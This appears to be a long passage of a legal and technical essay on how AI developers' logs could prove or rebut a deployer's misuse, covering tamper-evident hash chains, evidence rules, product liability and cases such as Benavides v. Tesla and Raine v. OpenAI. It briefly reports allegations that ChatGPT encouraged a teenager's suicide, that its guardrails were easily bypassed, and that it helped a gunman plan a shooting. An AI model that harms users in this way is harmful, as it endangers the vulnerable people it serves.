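The UK government asked for views on reform in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a copy of the official record, shows that in February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69, then withdrew it. In March she proposed a clause that would have removed the presumption and required court rules giving the other side a fair chance to challenge computer evidence. In the same debate Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, complained that the "absurdity" remained. He also asked the government to deal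 with civil cases, where a misuse dispute would usually arise.

The Ministry of Justice wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates but not data that a device merely captures or records. A developer's log would contain both, since the time of a request is recorded and a classifier's score of 0.93 for "cyber abuse" is generated. But Horizon's shortfalls were calculated from recorded sales, and some of the sales records were wrong too, so this distinction would not reliably show which entries to trust.

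### Hashes, chains and trees

A cryptographic hash chain can make it much harder to change a log unnoticed, because it uses each entry's hash to compute the next one. If a developer only stored a separate hash beside each entry, an employee who altered an entry could compute a new hash to match.

In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each entry's hash is the sum of its letters' positions in the alphabet plus seven times the previous hash, keeping only the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash counts as zero. The log for the lender's request has the entries "received", "decline" and "closed". Suppose the developer changes "decline" to "approve", whose letters add up to 93, so that the court will think the lender refused the applicant against the model's advice.

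| Entry | Letter sum | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. received | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| 2. decline, changed to approve | 52, then 93 | 7 × 71 + 52 = 549 | 7 × 71 + 93 = 590 |
| 3. closed | 58 | 7 × 549 + 58 = 3901, so 901 | 7 × 590 + 58 = 4188, so 188 |

Nobody edited the third entry, but its correct hash has changed as well. If the developer leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recomputes them finds a mismatch at the second entry. If it corrects only that hash, the mismatch moves to the third.

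With the toy function, the developer could change "decline" to "refer" without changing any hash, because the letters of both words add up to 52. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64 hexadecimal characters and is designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same hash.

A chain is awkward to check when a log has millions of entries from many customers, because verifying one entry means working through every later one. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, until a single value, the root, is left. To prove that one entry belongs to a tree of a million, the developer supplies only about 20 other hashes. The verifier combines them in order with the entry's own hash and checks that the result matches the root. The developer could prove this way that the lender's entry was in the log without showing the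 court anyone else's requests.

Neither structure stops the log's owner from rebuilding the whole log. If the developer changes the second entry and recomputes both later hashes, the new chain is consistent. The only sign of the change is that the last hash is now 188 instead of 901, and nobody will notice unless someone outside the company recorded the original value.

The last hash in the log has to be kept somewhere the owner can't alter it. One option is a timestamping service, a company that receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. Another is to print the hash. In 1995 a company called Surety began publishing a hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, where changing it would have meant altering every copy of the newspaper.

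The date on which the developer lodges its root hash matters more than the method. If it lodged the hash every midnight, it would have had about ten hours on 20 September to rewrite an entry from 14:02, but no reason to, because nobody had complained yet. By January, when the applicant's lawyer wrote, it would have had a motive, but a rewritten entry would no longer have matched the lodged hash. A hash lodged after the letter arrived would prove very little, because the developer could have rewritten the entry first.

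A lodged hash also remains useful after the developer deletes the text. If the lender kept its own copy of the model's answer, either company could hash that copy and compare the result with the lodged hash. Short entries can be guessed, since anyone could hash "approve" and "decline" and see which one matched. The software should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and store the number with the text. The parties would need to keep that number too to check the hash.

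### False and missing entries

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a record, but it can't show that the record was accurate when it was made. If Horizon had hashed and lodged every transaction, an engineer's later changes to a record would have left a mismatch. But a false shortfall that a bug created during recording would have entered the chain like any other entry, and the Post Office could have told the jury that nobody had tampered with it. Likewise, if a loan officer clicks "reviewed" on a file she hasn't read, the chain permanently records a review that never happened.

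Omissions are also hard to detect. The chain links only the entries that exist, so if the developer's software never logged the lender's request, the chain shows no gap. Numbering the requests helps only if someone other than the developer assigns the numbers. If the lender's software numbers each request before sending it, and the developer's log contains 8,411 and 8,413 but not 8,412, one of the two companies has to explain the missing request.

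The owner can also keep two logs and show the honest one to the timestamping service and the other to the lender. Each log would pass its own checks. The lender can expose this only by comparing the root of the log it was shown with the root the service signed, so the service has to make the roots it signs available to customers as well as to the developer.

### Receipts that both sides hold

A countersigned receipt gives the other party its own record to compare with the log. When the developer's server answers a request, it also returns a signed statement containing the model version, the time, and hashes of the request and answer. The lender's software signs the same statement and sends it back, and both companies store it. Neither company can later change an entry on its own, and the lender can prove that a request took place even if it is missing from the developer's log.

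Receipts suit ordinary disputes between a developer and a deployer, but they don't protect the applicant, because the two companies could agree to discard the originals and sign new ones. They might do this if the lender had promised to cover the developer's losses and both would benefit from a record showing that the answer was "refer". A receipt also can't show that a loan officer read the file. A thief who copies both the API key and the lender's signing key could produce valid receipts in the lender's name, so the lender should keep the two keys apart.

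| Safeguard | What it catches | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain the owner keeps | Careless or partial alteration | The owner, by rebuilding the chain |
| Chain with its last value lodged outside | Any change after the lodging | The owner, before the lodging or by omitting entries |
| Receipts both companies sign | Changes or omissions by one company | Both companies acting together |
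| Independent witness to the log | Changes after the witness's copy, and some omissions | The owner, if the witness can't see how entries get in |

### Outside witnesses and assessors

Web browsers already depend on witnesses of this kind. Under Certificate Transparency, which Google started in 2013, companies that vouch for websites' identities record each certificate in public logs built on Merkle trees. Anyone can check that entries have only been added to a log, and site owners can look for certificates wrongly issued for their sites. These logs can be public because the certificates already are. API logs hold private loan files, so a witness could safely receive only the hashes unless it worked inside the developer.

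Some AI companies now give outside evaluators inside access. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

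These assessors study the safety of models and companies, not records as specific as one lender's refusal letters. If their scope allowed it, though, they could check whether any employee can edit the logs, or they could receive the nightly root themselves. Anthropic says its reviewers can't alter the record of their own access to customers' text, and an assessor could test that.

An assessor could also send test requests from ordinary accounts and look for them in the log later. If the developer's software were losing 1 per cent of entries at random, 500 test requests would have a 99.3 per cent chance of revealing at least one loss. The test would not catch an employee who deleted only the lender's entry, so the assessor would also want the root from that night.

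Brundage and colleagues grade such audits on four levels, according to how much auditors must trust the company. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. They could rule out material deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Their proposal would also require auditors to disclose financial ties to the companies they examine. An assessor's statement that a log is sound is therefore more credible than the developer's own, but a lawyer would still ask who chose the assessor, what the assessor had access to, and what the developer cut from the report.

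### What an audit trail costs

Ojewale and colleagues propose a broader tamper-evident record that would cover decisions as well as technical events. Small pieces of software, which they call emitters, report each event to a store that accepts new entries but not changes to existing ones, and that an auditor can search and verify. The store also records approvals, waivers and their reasons as separate entries. Shared identifiers would let an investigator match the lender's records with the developer's, even if each company disclosed only part of its own.

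The paper includes an open-source Python library and describes its overhead as modest. Arithmetic supports this, at least for the hashing. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so a developer that logged 100 million requests a day would add 3.2 gigabytes of hashes, far less than the requests themselves would occupy. Two common digital signatures would add another 128 bytes to each receipt. The greater burden is probably on staff time, because engineers and managers have to record why they approved each change, and people in a hurry will write entries such as "as discussed" that don't explain the decision.

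### Getting a log into an American court

In the United States, the rules of evidence would apply to the applicant's lawsuit. They matter less in disputes between the developer and the lender, because arbitrators generally need not apply them. In federal court, a party that offers a log must overcome two main objections: that the log may not be what the party claims, and that it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what the statement asserts is true.

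**Authenticity.** Since December 2017, a written certificate has been able to replace a live witness in authenticating electronic records in US federal courts. Under Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person certifies that an electronic system produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), such a person certifies that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. The party must give notice and let its opponent inspect the material. A matching hash shows only that the copy in court is the same as the file on the developer's server when the technician copied it. To show that the file hadn't changed since September, the developer would also need a hash chain and a hash value lodged with a third party.

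**Hearsay.** Courts have generally held that data a machine records without human input isn't hearsay, because no person made a statement. The time and size of the lender's request are data of this kind. A reviewer's note that the lender "refuses credit without human review" is a person's statement, so the developer would need the business-records exception in Rule 803(6). That exception covers a record that someone with knowledge made at or near the time, as a regular practice of the business, unless the opponent shows that the source or circumstances make it untrustworthy.

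In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train driver gave the railway a statement two days after a collision at a level crossing, and died before the trial. The railway argued that it took such statements routinely, but the Supreme Court excluded this one because its main use was "in litigating, not in railroading". Notes that an abuse team makes as part of its daily work should pass that test. A report that the developer's investigators wrote after the applicant's lawyer got in touch would be much more likely to be excluded, even if it were accurate, so the developer is better off having its reviewers write proper findings during the original review.

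Admission is only the first step, because the jury can still decide that the log proves little.

#### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rule changes for the federal courts, worried that a party could avoid these requirements by offering an AI system's output without an expert, for example through an employee who merely "pressed the button". Its proposed Rule 707 would have applied the same requirements to "machine-generated" evidence.

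The committee published the draft for comment in August 2025 and decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Commenters complained mostly about the wording. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, objected that "machine-generated" would literally cover a computer printout. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent the rule back for more study in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version is more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned an October symposium on whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

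The committee's redraft is still a useful guide to what a cautious judge might want. It covers only artificial intelligence, defined as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and it also requires notice to the other side. It wouldn't cover a request's time and account number, but it would probably cover a classifier's score, so the developer would need someone to explain the threshold and the error rates. The model's "decline" is also an AI recommendation, but the rule shouldn't apply to it because the applicant would offer it to show what the lender received, not as an expert opinion on her credit.

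### When the records are gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of electronic records that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the records and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the deletion. The judge can impose severe penalties, such as instructing the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

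If the developer deleted the lender's content on 20 October under its normal schedule, and nobody had threatened to sue, it broke no duty to preserve that content. If the applicant's lawyer had written on 5 October and the developer had forgotten to suspend the schedule, the judge could order measures to make up for the loss, but could not tell the jury to presume that the deleted content was unfavorable to the developer. The developer would face that instruction if an employee had read the letter and deliberately let the deletion go ahead. *Acting with AI* proposes making such adverse inferences a regular response to missing logs, and the intent requirement is the main obstacle in federal court.

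The rule binds parties, and the lender in this case isn't one yet. A written request to preserve the loan officers' queue log may not create a duty by itself, so the developer would have to follow it quickly with a subpoena or a claim. The lender may already have a duty if the applicant has complained to it and a lawsuit looks likely.

### A Canadian contrast

Canada's federal Evidence Act also starts with the system that kept the record, but its presumptions depend partly on who kept it. Absent contrary evidence, a court will presume that an electronic record system was sound if the record came from the opposing party, or if an outsider made it in the ordinary course of business and not under the control of the party now relying on it. A party that offers its own records has to produce some evidence that the computer was working properly, or that a fault didn't affect the records. The provinces,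 whose law governs most civil disputes, have broadly similar statutes.

Guidance published in 2026 for Canadian judges also warns against doubting evidence too easily. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the guidance covers both fabricated evidence and attempts to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Lee cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court accepted that convincing fakes exist but rejected an unsupported claim that police footage was fake. A lender whose only answer to a damaging log entry was that anyone can edit a log would probably fail too.

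Under rules like Canada's, the developer could use the loan officers' log against the lender more easily than the lender could use it in its own defence. Likewise, the lender could use the developer's content log against the developer more easily than the developer could use it in its own defence. The applicant, who kept neither log, could use both.

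## Misuse as a defence in product liability

Even if a court accepts the developer's log as accurate, it may still have to decide whether the deployer's misuse matters legally. Misuse usually matters in a contract suit between the two companies. But when an injured person sues the maker of a product, the law often expects the maker to have planned for careless customers. Proof of misuse may then reduce the damages the maker owes, or let it recover them from the deployer, without ending its liability to the injured person.

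The refused loan applicant probably couldn't bring a product liability claim, because these generally cover personal injury and property damage. Suppose that a pharmacy chain uses the same developer's model to check prescriptions. The contract requires a pharmacist to confirm every answer, but the chain switches off that step on night shifts to save money. One night the model misreads a decimal point, and a patient takes ten times the right dose and spends a month in hospital. She sues the developer, which blames the chain.

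### How a maker argues misuse

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 2 lists three kinds of defect: a departure from the intended design, an unsafe design, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

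Comment p to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability does not treat misuse as a separate category. A customer's misuse or alteration can affect whether the product is found defective, what is found to have caused the harm, or how a court divides responsibility. The maker must consider foreseeable misuse when it chooses a design. The customer's conduct defeats a claim of defect only when it was so unreasonable, unusual and costly to prevent that the maker had no duty to guard against it.

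Under Section 17, on shared fault, a court may reduce an injured person's damages if her own carelessness combined with the defect to cause the harm. The patient only took the pills she was given, so her damages would not be reduced on that ground. Whether the chain's carelessness reduces what the developer pays depends on each state's general rules for dividing damages among wrongdoers. California's standard jury instruction on misuse requires the maker to prove conduct so "highly extraordinary" that it should count as the sole cause of the harm.

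The developer's argument against the patient has several premises, and different records bear on each one.

| What the developer must argue | Records that would support it | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The chain broke the rule | The terms in force, and the software change that removed the pharmacist's step | A sales presentation that showed checks running unattended |
| The developer could not have foreseen this | A complaints file with no sign of the practice | The rule itself, and support tickets from other pharmacies |
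| No reasonable design would have prevented the harm | Tests of the alternatives it rejected | An internal proposal to hold unusual doses until somebody confirmed them |
| The missing check caused the overdose | Day-shift records of pharmacists catching such errors | Day-shift records of pharmacists letting them through |
| The chain deserves most of the blame | A dated warning to the chain | The same warning, if the developer kept supplying the chain |

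Foreseeability is the hardest part of this defence for a developer, because a published ban is evidence that somebody foresaw the banned use. A company that writes "a pharmacist must confirm every dose" clearly foresaw that a pharmacy might skip the step. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly argue that developers' public warnings tend to support the conclusion that serious misuse of their models is foreseeable. They add that foreseeability doesn't always decide liability. Some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society.

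The developer has a better argument about design. It could have refused to answer unless the request included a pharmacist's code, but the chain's software could have filled in the code automatically. The chain can fake compliance with any safeguard that depends on what happens inside the pharmacy, and the patient's lawyers would have to propose an alternative design that would have worked despite this.

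### What a car records

Carmakers have been blaming drivers for much longer than AI developers have been blaming deployers, and modern cars hold a standard record of the last seconds before a crash. An event data recorder, usually in the airbag control unit, keeps this record. The US government doesn't require carmakers to install one, but nearly all new cars have one. A federal rule, Part 563, lists what any recorder in a light vehicle must store.

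The list's fifteen basic items include the car's speed, the position of the accelerator and whether the brake was on, recorded twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. The recorder also stores the change in speed during the impact, the driver's seat belt status and the timing of the airbags. In December 2024 the regulator adopted a rule to lengthen the pre-crash record for later vehicles to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second.

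Part 563 also requires the carmaker to ensure that a tool for reading the data is on sale to the public, so an injured person's expert can download the data without the carmaker's help. Under the federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else generally needs that person's consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions for safety investigations, emergency medical care and research that doesn't identify anyone.

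If a driver kept his foot on the accelerator and never braked, the car's event data recorder shows it. But the data it is required to record don't include where he was looking, whether the car had warned him, or whether software was steering. Companies that sell driver-assistance systems log some of this separately, often on their own servers, where the car's owner has no tool to read it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

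On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

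Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame, and it had unusually good evidence. He admitted he had been careless. He had taken his eyes off the road, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued mainly that his misuse was foreseeable, because Tesla had invited inattention through its marketing and had let Autopilot run on roads it wasn't designed for. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that even the name Autopilot showed Tesla was willing to mislead people.

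In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies a total of about $129 million. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own share, so proving the driver's misuse saved Tesla about $86 million. It did not reduce the $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a company for its own conduct and were almost five times the compensation Tesla owed.

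#### The missing snapshot

The two sides also fought over data that Tesla had said it didn't have. According to press reports, the car sent Tesla a package of sensor and video data within minutes of the crash and then removed its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the package. A forensic expert hired by their lawyers used traces recovered from the car's computer to show that Tesla had received it. Tesla then produced the data and said it had made an honest mistake, while the plaintiffs accused the company of hiding the data.

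Whichever account is right, the dispute made it harder for Tesla to ask for the jury's trust. The plaintiffs won the point only because the wrecked car still existed and an expert could examine it. A patient suing an AI developer has no wreck to examine. The nearest equivalent would be the pharmacy chain's copy of the requests, which the chain has its own reasons not to disclose.

#### The appeal

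Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which is backing Tesla. Insurers, the technology trade group NetChoice and a group that campaigns for limits on injury suits joined the Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* in July. They object to the size of the punitive award and to any duty to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry.

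If the court accepts that objection, an AI developer could also argue that it had no duty to hold back unusual doses until somebody confirmed them, since none of its rivals did so. But a whole industry could then avoid liability by leaving out the same safeguard.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to overturn the judgment. If it doesn't, they want the punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million.

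### OpenAI's defence in Raine

The best-known use of the misuse defence for an AI system concerns an individual user rather than a deployer. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged and helped him. Davies (2025) reported in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* that OpenAI blamed the death on his "misuse" of ChatGPT and argued that his use was unauthorised, unintended, improper or unforeseeable. The company said he should not have used the service without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures.

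OpenAI's filing covers both causation and shared fault. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI as saying that Adam's use of ChatGPT "caused or contributed to" the harm, "in whole or in part". If a jury found that ChatGPT played a part, OpenAI could still ask it to assign some of the responsibility to Adam.

OpenAI drew its evidence from the teen's conversations with ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted selected passages that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

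The parents rely on the same conversations. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 with scores above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. It also alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16.

If those allegations are true, they undermine two premises of OpenAI's argument. A company that had a record of the user's age would struggle to rely on a parental consent rule that it did nothing to enforce. The use can hardly have been unforeseeable if the company had a rule against it and software to detect it.

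The complaint presents the scores as what OpenAI's own systems recorded at the time. A court would have to establish whether that is true or whether somebody produced them later by running the messages through a moderation tool. Scores produced later would prove little about what OpenAI knew in the spring of 2025. The complaint also alleges that the last image Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored zero for self-harm risk. That score suggests that no alarm reached OpenAI's staff at that moment, but it is also evidence that the safeguard didn't work.

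No court has ruled on the misuse defence in *Raine*. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The California Superior Court's order on the petition (2026) lists *Raine* among them.

### Other cases against AI developers

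*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new suits in two days of October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of describing its products as safe when they were harmful. Proof that a particular user broke the terms would be a weak defence to that charge, because it wouldn't show that the company's statements were true. The complaints also allege that people can easily get around the guardrails, which bears directly on whether OpenAI could have foreseen misuse.

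In Florida, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The gunman's chat history would be the obvious evidence of whether OpenAI could have known. The company has also invoked free speech, and the widow replies that the First Amendment doesn't protect its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

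In April 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss or pause another death case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, while the state lawsuits proceed. He doubted that the state cases would resolve everything in the federal one (Daily Journal, 2026). His ruling was about which court should act and did not address fault.

Plaintiffs can sometimes get the logs quickly. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a woman who sued OpenAI in April because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April. She got this order even though the account wasn't hers, so a developer can't assume that only its own side will read the logs.

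#### When the developer blames a deployer

In all of these cases the developer ran the product itself. No court appears to have decided a product liability case in which an AI developer defended itself by proving that a deployer had misused its model. Such a decision is probably a long way off because, according to Van der Merwe and colleagues, the great majority of viable injury claims settle before judgment.

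The lawsuit over Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with invented characters, came fairly close. A Florida mother sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed her product claims to go forward where they concerned defects in the app. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats the decision as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to call AI software a product. The judge also let her pursue Google on the theory that its technology was a component of the app. Google answered that it had not designed or managed the app, much as the developer in the pharmacy case would. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so Google's answer was never tested at trial.

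OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT is a product, calling it a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If courts agree, injured people will usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Misuse would still matter, because the jury would ask what a careful developer would have done about it.

A discrimination case against Workday, which sells recruitment software, shows how a court might handle the factual question. Derek Mobley sued after more than a hundred employers who used the software had rejected him. Workday argued that its customers controlled hiring. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that the employers had delegated part of the decision to the software. She noted that one rejection email had reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after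 he applied. At that early stage, this timing was enough to suggest that no person had looked at his application.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which is unclear about whether it covers software. The model version in a developer's log could therefore help determine which law governs a claim. This may be hard to determine for a model that launched in November 2026 and has since had several updates, because a substantially modified product can count as a new one.

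Article 4 of the new directive lists software as a product. According to the recitals (the explanatory notes at the front), this covers AI systems however the company supplies them, including as a cloud service. The directive excludes free and open-source software only if its provider developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity.

Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness if a defective product causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't qualify on their own, so the directive would help the pharmacy's patient but not the lender's applicant.

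As in the United States, misuse first affects whether the product was defective. Under Article 7 a court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the recitals includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A tired night pharmacist who confirms answers without reading them resembles that operator, but a pharmacy chain that removes the pharmacist altogether fits the recitals less clearly.

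#### Evidence and presumptions

Under Article 9, an injured person who has presented enough to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The defendant can also ask the court to order her to disclose evidence. But Article 9 applies only between claimant and defendant, so a developer that needs the pharmacy chain's logs must use national court procedure or its contract.

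The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 helps her in several situations:

- If the defendant fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, or malfunctioned obviously in foreseeable use.
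- If proof is excessively difficult for her because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is at least likely, the court presumes that too.

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, and logs are the natural evidence to use. A claimant has three years to sue once she knows about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to sue generally expires ten years after the product reached the market. A developer that keeps content for only 30 days could face a claim several years later with no records to rebut a presumption.

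#### Article 13

If both a defect and a third party's act caused the damage, Article 13 forbids the court to reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The victim's own fault can still reduce it. So if the model's mistake amounted to a defect, the patient could recover full damages from the developer, even if the chain was mostly to blame.

In *Benavides*, Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation because the driver was responsible for the rest. Under a rule like Article 13, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million, ignoring anything the driver had already paid in settlement. It could then have tried to recover about $86 million from the driver, who had ordinary car insurance.

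For a developer in the EU, proof that a deployer misused the system is mainly useful for recovering money from the deployer, so its value depends on what the deployer can pay. The Product Liability Directive leaves recovery between companies to national law and their contracts, which is much of the reason the indemnity in the developer's terms matters.

The developer can escape liability to the patient in narrower ways. It can show that its model wasn't defective, or that the chain's act alone caused the overdose. If another company built the prescription software around the model, the developer is a component manufacturer, and Article 11 exempts it if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into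 service, becomes a manufacturer itself. On these points, records of who designed and changed the night-shift workflow would help the developer more than records of a breach of its usage policy.

A pharmacy chain that only uses the software is not normally a manufacturer, so the patient would have to sue it under national fault-based or contract law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in some of those claims, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

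### American bills on who pays

Two federal bills from 2025 would set by statute part of how blame is divided between developers and deployers. One, the AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design and failure to warn. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or by intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended use.

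Because the bill's misuse rule uses the word "intentionally", the deployer's knowledge would be an essential fact, and the rule would not apply if the chain had bypassed the pharmacist's step by accident. The developer would also need clear records of the intended use, because it would be hard to show that the chain had contradicted a description as vague as "clinical support". Developers couldn't simply get the same result through their contracts, because the bill would restrict terms that unreasonably limit their liability.

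Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act favors developers more openly. It would protect them from civil claims over errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their system to serve a client, provided that the developer has published specified information about the model. A developer would lose this protection through reckless or deliberate misconduct. The deciding record would be the published documentation and its date. The pharmacy's misuse might remove the developer's protection, because no pharmacist was using the system when it made the mistake.

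Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a developer could still argue that the deployer was at fault.

### Why a developer might keep fewer records

Records that prove a deployer's misuse can also prove that the developer knew about it or should have. Suppose the pharmacy's model sent its approvals to the dispensing software through a tool call, and the developer's log shows the software accepting them within a second, all night, for five months. That is strong evidence that nobody was checking the approvals, but the patient's lawyer would ask why the developer had the log all that time and never looked at it. xAI's record of a user rewording refused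 prompts could be used against xAI in the same way.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a company might hesitate to keep logs. Suppose a developer faces 100 claims of $400,000 each and, without logs, loses half of them, at a cost of $20 million. With logs, 60 claims are clearly due to a deployer's misuse, and the developer loses only 10 of those. In the other 40, the logs show warning signs that the developer missed, and it loses 36. The total cost is $18.4 million, a saving of $1.6 million. But a single punitive award in the same proportion to compensation as Tesla's would be about $1.9 million, more than the saving. A more careful company would miss fewer warning signs. Still, the calculation suggests that a developer's attitude to logging may depend less on ordinary damages than on its fear of one large punitive award.

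Law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially worrying because society relies on those same companies to discover the risks. In the Raine case, for example, the family's amended complaint quoted an August 2025 post in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as proof that the company had known about the problem. The family was entitled to do so, but another company's lawyers might now advise against publishing such a post.

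Developers also have reasons to keep logs. Where the maker has to prove misuse, as in California, a developer without logs may be unable to do so. American courts can punish a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, though not one that never collected any. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most developers keep content for 30 days and review anything flagged, one that keeps nothing will look careless.

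The EU's presumptions are weaker when a company kept no logs. Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company that never logged a request isn't withholding evidence of it. The recitals partly address this, because a court can presume a defect if a product lacks the means of logging that the law requires. The AI Act will impose such a requirement on high-risk AI systems from December 2027 at the earliest. Providers of general-purpose models sold through an API have no equivalent duty to log each customer's requests.

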